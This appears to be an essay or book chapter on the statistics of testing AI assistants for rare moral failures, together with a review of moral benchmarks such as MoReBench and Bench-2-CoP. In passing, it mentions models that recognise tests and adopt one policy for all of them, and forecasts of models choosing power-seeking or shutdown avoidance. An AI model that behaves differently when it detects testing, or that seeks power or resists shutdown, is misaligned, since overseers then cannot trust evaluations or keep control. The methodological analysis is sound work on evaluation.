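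Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a fault that causes failures less often and improves the program less. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

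Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a program with no failures in testing will keep running without one, if the observer knows nothing else about it. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Kalra and Paddock found a similar gap for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.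 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injury rates.

Language models are in some ways easier to test than flight-control systems. Butler and Finelli's figures are so large partly because a flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second and they assumed tests would run at the same speed. They calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system with one input a month, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. An assistant that makes 200 moral choices a day can also be tested much faster than it is used, because a developer can run thousands of cases in an hour.

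Testers must also determine whether each output was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. For moral cases, this is probably most of the work. If a panel spent ten minutes on each case, 2,995 cases would take about 500 hours, and three million would take half a million hours, or nearly 300 working years for one panel. The developer could use another model as the judge, but the judge's mistakes would weaken the claim. If it missed half of the serious failures, a test with no detected failures would support only an upper limit on the failure rate twice as high as with a perfect judge.

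### Cases that match use

The bound assumes that the tester draws cases in the proportions in which they will occur in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers have no method for predicting it in one environment from results in another. If people invent a benchmark's cases, the bound applies only to the kinds of situations they tend to invent.

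Suppose that one in 100 of the woman's refusals is the kind that she and her doctor agreed would be a sign of relapse, and that the assistant handles only half of these correctly but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its true failure rate on refusals is then 0.5 per cent. A developer who tests it on 2,995 ordinary refusals may well see no failures and claim a rate of at most 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. Testing another 10,000 ordinary refusals would make the developer more confident in the same mistake. A random sample of 2,995 from all refusals would have shown about 15 failures.

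A tester can include extra cases of a rare and dangerous kind if she then weights them by how often they occur in use. If dangerous situations make up one in 1,000 of the assistant's choices, testing 299 of them without a failure limits the failure rate among them to 1 per cent, and their contribution to the overall rate to 1 in 100,000. A random sample would need about 299,000 cases to include that many dangerous ones. She would still need a separate sample of the other choices, and good evidence that dangerous ones are really that rare.

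Difficult cases can also be informative even if they don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur imagines a test that a bad system would fail 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent of the time. Passing it once is as strong evidence that a system is good as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts in a row, if a bad system fails one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and a good one fails one in 2,000. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would need to know the rates for real systems. Even then, the result would help her tell which of the two types of system she had, but not how often it would fail in actual use.

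### Many trials on few cases

The results must also be independent, and repeated trials on one case usually aren't. If an assistant reveals a patient's condition to a visitor in one run, it will probably do so in many other runs of the same case. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if results for the same case are no more alike than results for different cases, and 1 if every trial on a case gives the same result.

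When there are *n* trials altogether, with *m* on each case, the variance of the average result is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for *n* independent trials. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials per model on three scenarios, so *m* is 3,500. If *r* were 0.5, those trials would be equivalent to 10,500 / 1,750.5, or about six, independent ones. A million trials on the same three scenarios would also be equivalent to about six, because the effective sample size approaches the number of cases divided by *r* as *m* grows. Their experiment had a different purpose, and they themselves call three scenarios a small sample.

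A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found that the correlation between repeated runs of AI agents ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on a benchmark of agent tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on one that tests reasoning and information retrieval. Over the first range, the 10,500 trials would be equivalent to between about four and ten independent ones. The correlation for rare moral failures could be quite different, so a developer would have to measure it.

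The same problem affects the 500 clean results that the home assistant's developer reported. Results from 500 independent cases would limit the failure rate to 0.6 per cent, but results from five cases run 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about ten independent trials and would limit it only to roughly 26 per cent. The 26 per cent figure is only a guide, because the formula concerns the precision of an average and the exact bound depends on how failure rates vary between cases.

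Published results often ignore the fact that repeated samples of the same item are not independent. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing language model evaluations, Miller showed in 2024 that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for this. If the standard error triples, the data give only as much precision as a ninth as many independent trials.

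Repeating a case still helps to show what a system usually does in it. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of a small Llama model on a harmful prompt matched the majority result of 20 runs 92.5 per cent of the time, and three runs raised agreement to 95 per cent. It is therefore better to run many cases a few times each than a few cases thousands of times. The cases should differ in substance, since 50 variations on one author's template are also likely to give similar results.

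Kaur points out that if a model can recognise tests and adopts a single policy for all of them, every result reflects that policy, so a longer test may reveal little more about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound ignores everything the developer knew before testing. One of the researchers who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argued in a December 2025 message to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list that this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions to make it safe. The researcher still found such calculations useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little evidence.

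Bayesian inference can include prior knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before the test and updating these probabilities with the results. But a developer can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when the test finds few or no failures.

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars, requires only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets some engineering target. Many sets of starting probabilities are consistent with that belief. The method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test. If there are no failures, the worst possibility is that a good system only just meets the target and a bad one is only just over the claimed limit. With prior confidence *θ*, target *ε* and limit *p*, the confidence after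 *n* clean cases is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the engineering target is 1 in 10,000. To end with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs the following numbers of clean cases:

| Confidence before the test that the system meets the target | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 80 per cent | 1,731 |
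| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

Weak prior confidence does not reduce the number of test cases needed below the 2,995 required by the ordinary calculation, although "confidence" means something different in the two calculations. With strong prior confidence, far fewer cases are needed, but the claim then rests mostly on the earlier evidence.

A failure also adds more to the number of cases required under this method. With 80 per cent prior confidence, and one in a million as the lowest failure rate any system could achieve, a single failure raises the requirement from 1,731 cases to about 8,500. This is because, after a failure, the most pessimistic assumption is that a good system would be almost perfect, which makes the failure strong evidence of a bad one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to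 tests that are not independent. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as favourable results accumulate, which makes the testing futile.

For a car, the prior confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified separately. A proven set of rules for acting on refusals would provide similar support for that part of an assistant's behaviour. Evidence of moral competence could also justify some prior confidence, which is perhaps the clearest statistical reason to test for moral competence as well as performance. However, no accepted method converts such evidence into a percentage.

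A developer's past successes justify only modest confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *s* products of a method have been good, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will be good is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2). Eight successful assistants would therefore justify 90 per cent confidence in the ninth, provided that the developer knew all eight had met the target and that the ninth was similar in the ways that matter, which a newly trained model may not be.

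### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a developer plans 299 cases, sees one failure, and adds 174 more because the table allows one failure in 473. If she passes a system after either 299 clean cases or 473 with one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. The calculation for 473 cases assumes that the system has only one chance to pass. If she were willing to extend the test indefinitely and checked the table after every case, this system would eventually pass.

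A *sequential stopping rule* avoids this by fixing in advance what the tester will do after every possible series of results. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. Suppose a developer wants to accept systems that fail 1 time in 1,000 and reject those that fail 1 time in 100, with a 5 per cent chance of either error. She starts with a ratio of 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, because a pass is slightly less likely from a system that fails 1 time in 100, and each failure multiplies it by 10. She accepts the system if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19.

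This rule accepts the system after 326 cases without a failure. One failure raises that number by about 255, and two failures early in the test lead to rejection. If a system fails one case in ten, the rule would usually reject it after about 20 cases, which saves a lot of judging.

No stopping rule can safely accept a system for the 1 per cent claim after fewer than 299 clean cases, because a system that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would pass a shorter run more than 5 per cent of the time. Sequential rules therefore shorten testing mainly for systems that turn out to be bad. They also require independent cases and a gap between the failure rates the developer wants to accept and those she wants to reject. A narrower gap requires a longer test.

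### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A trial normally records only a pass or a failure. But a system may pass one case with no chance of failing it and pass another only by luck. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *q* that each query makes the model produce a particular bad behaviour, then rank the queries by the score −log(−log *q*). According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line at the top of the ranking. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

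They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of set sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 on questions where none of the instructions used to make the forecast had made the bad choice the more likely one. They caution that such answers may not match the model's behaviour in open-ended situations.

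A developer could use this method on moral cases, but a factor of ten is a large error when using the result to decide whether a system is within its tolerated failure rate. The forecast also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the tested ones, and that the ten highest scores already show the pattern of the extremes. If no refusal in the tests signals relapse, the developer cannot tell from the scores for ordinary refusals how the assistant would handle one that does. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times as large as the tested ones, but did not study changes in the kind of query.

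Later methods mostly reduce the number of trials on a single case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The tester creates an unsafe version of the model that fails more often, samples from it, and corrects for the difference. If a bad answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The paper reports estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, a number that would usually include no failures under ordinary sampling.

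The correction works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become erratic or collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures. For example, an altered assistant that often hides tablets in food would do little to help estimate how often the original keeps quiet about a dangerous missed dose. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. Its method uses signals from inside the model to periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure. Importance sampling and related methods could show that a case is more dangerous than it looked, but they can't make up for cases the developer never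 wrote.

### Shortened benchmarks

Testing is expensive, so developers sometimes use only a small part of a benchmark, chosen to reproduce the average score on the whole. This works for averages because many questions are redundant. If models that answer one question correctly nearly always answer another correctly, one of the two is enough to predict the average score.

A rare failure hardly affects the average. Systems that fail 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 1,000 score 99 and 99.9 per cent, and a subset of questions that estimates scores to within two points can't distinguish them. The worse system would pass 100 random cases 37 per cent of the time, and even passing them all wouldn't rule out failure rates up to 3 per cent. Selecting the questions can make this worse, because a question that almost every model gets right does little to predict differences in their scores and is an obvious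 one to drop. The few models that get it wrong may be making the kind of mistake that the developer needs to find.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Testers who find and repair failures often want to know how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for a similar problem in wartime codebreaking. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

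Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent cases and sorts the failures into kinds, such as revealing a diagnosis to a visitor or ignoring a refusal made by gesture. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. Those 12 cases are the only ones whose failure would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. The chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure is therefore about 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

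Even if the developer could repair every kind of failure she had seen without causing new ones, the system would still fail about 1.2 per cent of the time. That is 12 times a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000. Kinds of failure seen many times don't enter the estimate, however serious they are, because it covers only kinds she hasn't seen.

The estimate depends on how finely she sorts the failures. If she treats every visitor and every diagnosis as a separate kind, many more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, but after 1,000 cases the chance of a new kind could still be 0.3 per cent. The formula also does not measure severity, so the next new kind of failure could be a tactless remark or a hidden tablet.

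## What existing moral benchmarks cover

A failure rate measured on a sample of cases applies only to the situations that the sample represents. A developer without a record of the situations her system will meet will probably start with a published benchmark, so she needs to know which situations it includes.

### Sixty-nine evaluations

Snoswell and colleagues looked for papers that test the moral competence of language models. They found 69 from 2020 to mid-2025, 34 of them from 2024 alone, and recorded what cases each paper used, what behaviour it examined and how it scored that behaviour. These are the main counts (a paper can appear in several rows):

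| What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Uses artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Uses staged everyday scenarios | 24 | 35% |
| Uses cases found in real life | 14 | 20% |
| Asks the model to justify its verdict | 33 | 48% |
| Tests how the model weighs relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Tests whether the model knows it needs more information | 3 | 4% |
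| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Checks consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 | 41% |
| Checks whether verdicts fall within reasonable bounds | 10 | 15% |

The fixed sets range in size from 8 short cases in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Despite its size, the trolley set covers only one kind of choice.

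Snoswell and colleagues' main criticism is that nearly all these papers use "moral packaging", meaning that the description of each case already picks out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. A packaged case about the home assistant might state that a woman who understands the risk refuses her heart tablet while a neighbour is in the room. The real assistant would hear an afternoon's conversation about the neighbour's garden, with "not today, thanks" somewhere in it. It would have to work out that this was a refusal and that the neighbour could overhear its reply. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gives models such raw material. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) present a set of text-based adventure games.

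Little of the work reviewed concerns AI systems that act. All but eight of the papers pose moral problems that a human would face, so, like the case of Hal and the insulin, they are better evidence of how an AI advises than of how it makes its own choices. Only five papers used anything other than text.

These are counts of papers, so a paper with eight cases counts as much as one with 97,000. They describe common practice in the field well, but they don't show how much of a developer's test space the existing cases cover. To find that out, someone has to divide the space into parts and count the cases in each.

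### Counting questions by category

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) made such a count for a different purpose. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, which lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do, such as use software tools) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do, such as make up facts). *Bench-2-CoP* used a language model to label each of 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, none devoted to morality, with the capabilities and propensities it tests. In an earlier check on 597 questions, the model's agreement with experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

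| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 | 0.16% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a question can belong to several categories. Four more categories have no questions: self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. Bias ranks differently in the two columns because a single benchmark supplies 96.4 per cent of the questions about it.

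Such a table is useful mainly for its empty rows. The large counts are harder to interpret because a question may be only weakly related to its category. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and are included because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. The 813 misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still ignore what its user wants.

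How categories are grouped can also inflate coverage figures. Prandi and colleagues count 88.2 per cent of the questions as relevant to the risk of harmful manipulation because they treat hallucination and bias as parts of that risk. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The smallest counts depend on the labelling model's accuracy in categories where it has hardly been checked. If 5 questions in 194,955 concern autonomy, a sample of 597 would probably contain none. Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even with a reasonable number of labelling errors. That seems right for the overall pattern, but the true number for autonomy could still be 5 or 50.

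A count also gives every question equal weight, regardless of how often the situation arises in use, how much harm a mistake would do, or whether a hundred questions are versions of one. It can reveal a gap only if the list has a category for what is missing. The home assistant's developer could sort her 500 cases by danger, understanding and the presence of visitors, and have cases for every combination, without discovering that she had none in which a refusal is a sign of relapse.

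### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas that scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. The model advises a person in 586 of the dilemmas and acts as an agent that has to decide for itself in the other 414. In one advice dilemma, a person wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In one agent dilemma, a research system could get scarce medicine to sick children if it bent the reporting rules.

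Most of the advisory dilemmas come from an earlier collection, DailyDilemmas, and most of the agent dilemmas come from AIRiskDilemmas, which concerns dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Others come from the ethics literature, student debating competitions and case studies. The researchers also generated longer versions of some dilemmas, adding factors that make the decision harder.

Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, 83 per cent of them from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, produced the benchmark's 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria specific to the case and a second reviewed them. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations and 24 per cent concern weighing them against each other logically. The rest cover clear reasoning, practical help and the avoidance of harmful or illegal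 advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

A second language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a response meets each criterion. To check it, two experts independently graded three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, and agreed well with each other (0.75 on the same scale as before). The researchers then picked one expert's labels at random and compared the judge with them on 7,176 pairs of response and criterion. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which falls when the judge misses a criterion that a response meets or credits one that the response doesn't. They calculated the score separately for each model and each of the two roles, and reported the lowest, 76.3 per cent. GPT-5 did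 only slightly better as a judge, at 77.5 per cent, and cost $156 instead of about $2.

If half of the criteria were met and false positives and false negatives were equally common, an F1 score of 76 per cent would mean about one label in four was wrong. Such errors partly cancel out in an average over 23 criteria and hundreds of dilemmas. They matter much more when a conclusion depends on one criterion, such as whether an answer recommends hiding a tablet in someone's food.

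The main results concern the models' thinking traces, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. For some commercial models, only a summary was available. The researchers tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas and kept the other half private to keep it out of training data. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically, ranging from 27 to 65 per cent. The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, but the pattern is the same. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

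The largest model in a family often didn't score highest, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to meet a criterion. Correcting for length put the largest model first in four of the five families. A developer comparing two assistants would have to decide whether the raw or the length-corrected score matters to her. A carer may prefer advice that mentions the two decisive facts to advice that mentions fifteen.

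A score on this scale is also not a percentage of moral competence, since even good answers by experts get little more than half the marks. As a check on the criteria, experts wrote model answers of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. Their best answers scored 53 on average, and equally careful answers for the opposite conclusion scored 55. The similar averages are some evidence that the criteria don't favour one side.

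*MoReBench* separates acting from advising more clearly than most benchmarks do, but in its agent dilemmas the model only reasons in text about what an agent should do in a described situation. The dilemmas test how the model reasons about machines' choices, which is useful to know about a system that acts, but they don't test what it would choose if it could act.

### Different benchmarks, different spaces

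Benchmarks with similar names can sample quite different situations. Dennis and colleagues describe several:

| Benchmark | Source of the cases | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| UniMoral | Psychological studies and social media, in six languages | Predicts an action, classifies the moral principle, identifies the factors behind the decision and describes its consequences |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4 | Chooses between two actions, each linked to the values at stake |
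| Morables | 709 fables and short stories | Picks the moral of the story |
| MoralBench | Questionnaires and short scenarios from moral psychology | Agrees or disagrees, or picks the more acceptable of two statements |

UniMoral covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and records the moral and cultural profiles of the people who labelled its cases. This could expose failures that an English benchmark would miss. But people tend to post about conflicts they find painful or unusual, so its social media cases probably include few of the small decisions that make up most of an assistant's work. DailyDilemmas covers more everyday subjects, but GPT-4 wrote its dilemmas, so how often a situation appears depends on what GPT-4 tends to write when asked for one.

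The benchmarks also overlap. *MoReBench* took its advisory dilemmas from *DailyDilemmas*, so a developer who ran both and added up the cases would count some situations twice. Any gaps in the dilemmas GPT-4 generated for *DailyDilemmas* would affect both results.

### The objection that there is no right answer

Moral benchmarking assumes that testers can tell a good result from a bad one. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that this is impossible for ethics. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth, a set of answers known to be correct. Many moral benchmarks use dilemmas, which philosophers designed to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions. These dilemmas have no correct answers that could serve as a ground truth.

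Some researchers fill the gap with surveys. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. LaCroix and Luccioni object that a car matching the average response reflects only public opinion, and that what people say they want the car to do doesn't establish what it ought to do.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarking ethics fails whether or not *moral realism* is true. Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist, whatever anyone thinks. Emotivists, for example, reject it because they take "lying is wrong" to express an attitude, and error theorists reject it because they take all such claims to be false. If realism is false, a benchmark of ethics has nothing to measure. If it is true, benchmarking still fails because a system in the world can meet a potentially infinite number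 of situations, including rare and dangerous ones that no dataset contains. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to ask how well a system fits certain values, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

LaCroix and Luccioni published a slightly more cautious revision in 2025. In the draft, they called the question of whether a system's decision is "in fact" moral incoherent, while in the revision they call it "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)". They also respond to the objection that a benchmark might have correct moral answers without moral facts, just as a vision system can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses although unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real, and people agree on what a unicorn looks like. Without moral facts, a benchmark could at best measure agreement with social conventions, which vary between groups.

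This concession leaves room for most of what a developer needs. She can test whether her assistant treats refusals in ways a named panel of patients, nurses and relatives would accept, and report the result in those words. Tests can support that claim even if the panel is wrong about morality. The objection counts against calling the assistant "ethical" because it passed such a test, but it doesn't show that testing against a stated standard is impossible. The dispute among philosophers over moral realism shows only that researchers shouldn't take realism for granted.

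The argument from rare situations would apply equally to aircraft software. It rules out a guarantee, but not a limited claim about a failure rate.

### What the replies leave out

Researchers have proposed several ways to test without a single correct answer to every case. Each one changes what the tests cover.

One approach is to use only cases on which people widely agree. Dennis and colleagues complain that machine ethics has concentrated on dilemmas, when most people who consider using a machine want to know whether it has basic moral competence. They ask, for example, whether a healthcare system will put a patient's welfare ahead of its designers' sponsorship deals. Hardly anyone disputes the answer, so failing such a case would be strong evidence that a system lacks basic moral competence.

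A test that leaves out contested situations doesn't cover some of the decisions the assistant will face in the home. Suppose reasonable people disagree about one in five of the assistant's decisions on refusals, and the developer leaves these out. If tests show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 on the rest, the failure rate over all refusals could still be as high as about 20 per cent. This may be tolerable for a system that only advises, because it can explain the disagreement and let the carer decide, but a system that acts has to make the decision itself.

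Agreement also depends on who is on the panel. Similar people will agree about more cases than a varied group, so a developer could enlarge the set of agreed cases by choosing a less varied panel.

Another reply is to accept a range of answers, which Dennis and colleagues think a benchmark should ideally be able to do. Snoswell and colleagues likewise want models to be reasonable rather than correct. For them, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They count ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, though they later describe this part of the task as untouched.

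Snoswell and colleagues note that majority votes can produce inconsistent results, a problem that a range avoids. Suppose three carers agree that the assistant should call the doctor if missing a dose is dangerous and the woman doesn't understand the risk. The first thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks missing the dose is dangerous but that she understands the risk. The third thinks she doesn't understand the risk but that missing the dose is safe. Two of the three therefore think missing the dose is dangerous, and two think she doesn't understand the risk, but two oppose calling the doctor. A benchmark that recorded all three majority views as correct would contradict the rule that every carer accepts.

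A benchmark can keep contested situations by accepting a range of answers, but those cases may then be unable to reveal a failure. Each case in DailyDilemmas offers two actions and has no definitive right answer. If both actions are acceptable, a system that chooses at random will pass. Suppose 300 of a developer's 500 cases are like this. Only the other 200 can reveal a failure, and a system that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 1.5 per cent in situations like those 200. Comparing the system's answers across similar cases recovers some information without needing a correct answer, because random choices would be inconsistent.

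The remaining option is to score the system's reasons, as *MoReBench* does. Dennis and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that someone who can see which theory or priorities a machine used can reject its choice and still concede that it chose competently. Scoring reasons also bears directly on competence, not just performance.

But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its output. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they reviewed examined whether a model's justification was the basis for its verdict. In *MoReBench*, scores for thinking traces and final responses correlated at only 0.47 after correction for length, and with so few models even that could be due to chance. A test that scores only reasons also does not measure what the model does.

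Scoring reasons still requires agreement, but on some 23 considerations and their weights instead of on one verdict. The 0.75 agreement between the experts shows that they could tell whether a response met a criterion, but not that other philosophers, or the patients concerned, would have chosen the same criteria. Scoring reasons is probably most useful for a system that gives advice, because the carer reads the reasons and can act on a consideration she had missed even if she rejects the recommendation.

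### What a benchmark should publish

No one can judge a benchmark's coverage until its developers define the test space, including the languages it covers and whether the system acts or advises. "Moral reasoning" is too broad for anyone to say whether a set of cases covers it, but a critic could check how well the cases cover "choices by an assistant when an adult at home refuses a prescribed medicine."

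They would also have to publish how they divided that space and how many distinct cases each part contains. Variants of one scenario should count once, with the number of variants given separately. If a language model sorted the cases, checking a random sample of them all is not enough, because the model's error rate matters most in the parts with few cases. People could read every case the model put in those parts and search the rest for cases it missed.

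A benchmark's sampling rule specifies how its cases are selected. *MoReBench* names its sources, which tells a developer more than the total number of cases would, but no one can convert a topic's share of those sources into its share of real conversations. If the cases came from records of use instead, the benchmark could include the probability of selecting each kind of case. A developer with different users could then reweight the results, as long as the benchmark included enough of the cases that matter to her.

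Dropped cases are the easiest part of a benchmark to leave unreported, because readers never see them. Authors remove cases because experts disagree about them, because every answer seems acceptable, or because the content is unpleasant. *MoReBench* reports filtering out scenarios containing discrimination, bias or vulgar language. That was a sensible way to treat the experts who had to read the scenarios, but an assistant in a real home may well have to respond when a woman insults her carer because of the carer's race. If benchmark authors also reported how many scenarios they removed and of what kinds, developers could write their own replacements.

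## Experiments on whether a good result carries over to new cases

Knowing which situations a benchmark covers doesn't tell a developer how her system will behave in others. Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the *Nature* paper that draws the distinction between competence and performance. They value evidence of competence because it bears on situations that no test included. A new situation may not closely resemble any published example, but danger, consent and privacy come up constantly. UAB, where one of the co-authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a use that would need such evidence.

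But evidence about what drives a system's answers also comes from a finite number of tests. The home assistant might respond properly to danger and refusal in every test and still mishandle the refusal that signals a relapse. Competence gives the developer a reason to extrapolate, but the strength of that reason depends on how well her tests have isolated the considerations that drive the answers.

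Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in doing this. The first is the *facsimile problem*, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. When someone refuses a tablet, an assistant might write a good paragraph about autonomy only because such paragraphs usually follow similar stories in its training text. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance varies with the context. For example, whether the pharmacy is still open can affect how hard the assistant should press. The third is that people hold different values, and a system sold around the world needs a standard that takes this into account. One family may expect a daughter to have a say in her mother's treatment, while another would regard that as interference.

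They call for both confirmatory and adversarial tests. For the home assistant, a confirmatory test might check whether it is more persistent when missing a dose is more dangerous. An adversarial test might take a familiar story about someone refusing a pill and change one decisive fact that an imitator could easily overlook.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues ran something close to an adversarial test. They divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, combining the reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Six models and members of the public answered questions about all five. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, rather than scoring them against an answer key.

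The first experiment used 12 short cases from published collections. The second used 12 new ones, adapted from an unpublished database of everyday stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words from these and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score such that the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other. Converted into percentages, their scores for the first ability imply that each model would win the following share of comparisons with the human answers:

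| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Four models beat people at identifying relevant features in the published cases, but none did in the new cases. The results for weighing those features were similar. But no model did clearly worse than people in either experiment at explaining why features matter or at reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the published cases make models look better than they are because they come already framed as moral problems.

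The effect is real but moderate, since even the lowest-rated model would win about two comparisons in five. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. Unlike the old cases, the new ones were absent from the models' training data and had their relevant facts hidden among irrelevant detail. A model that had memorised published dilemmas would therefore do worse on the new cases even if it could handle irrelevant detail. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version of the new cases in which the relevant facts are easy to find.

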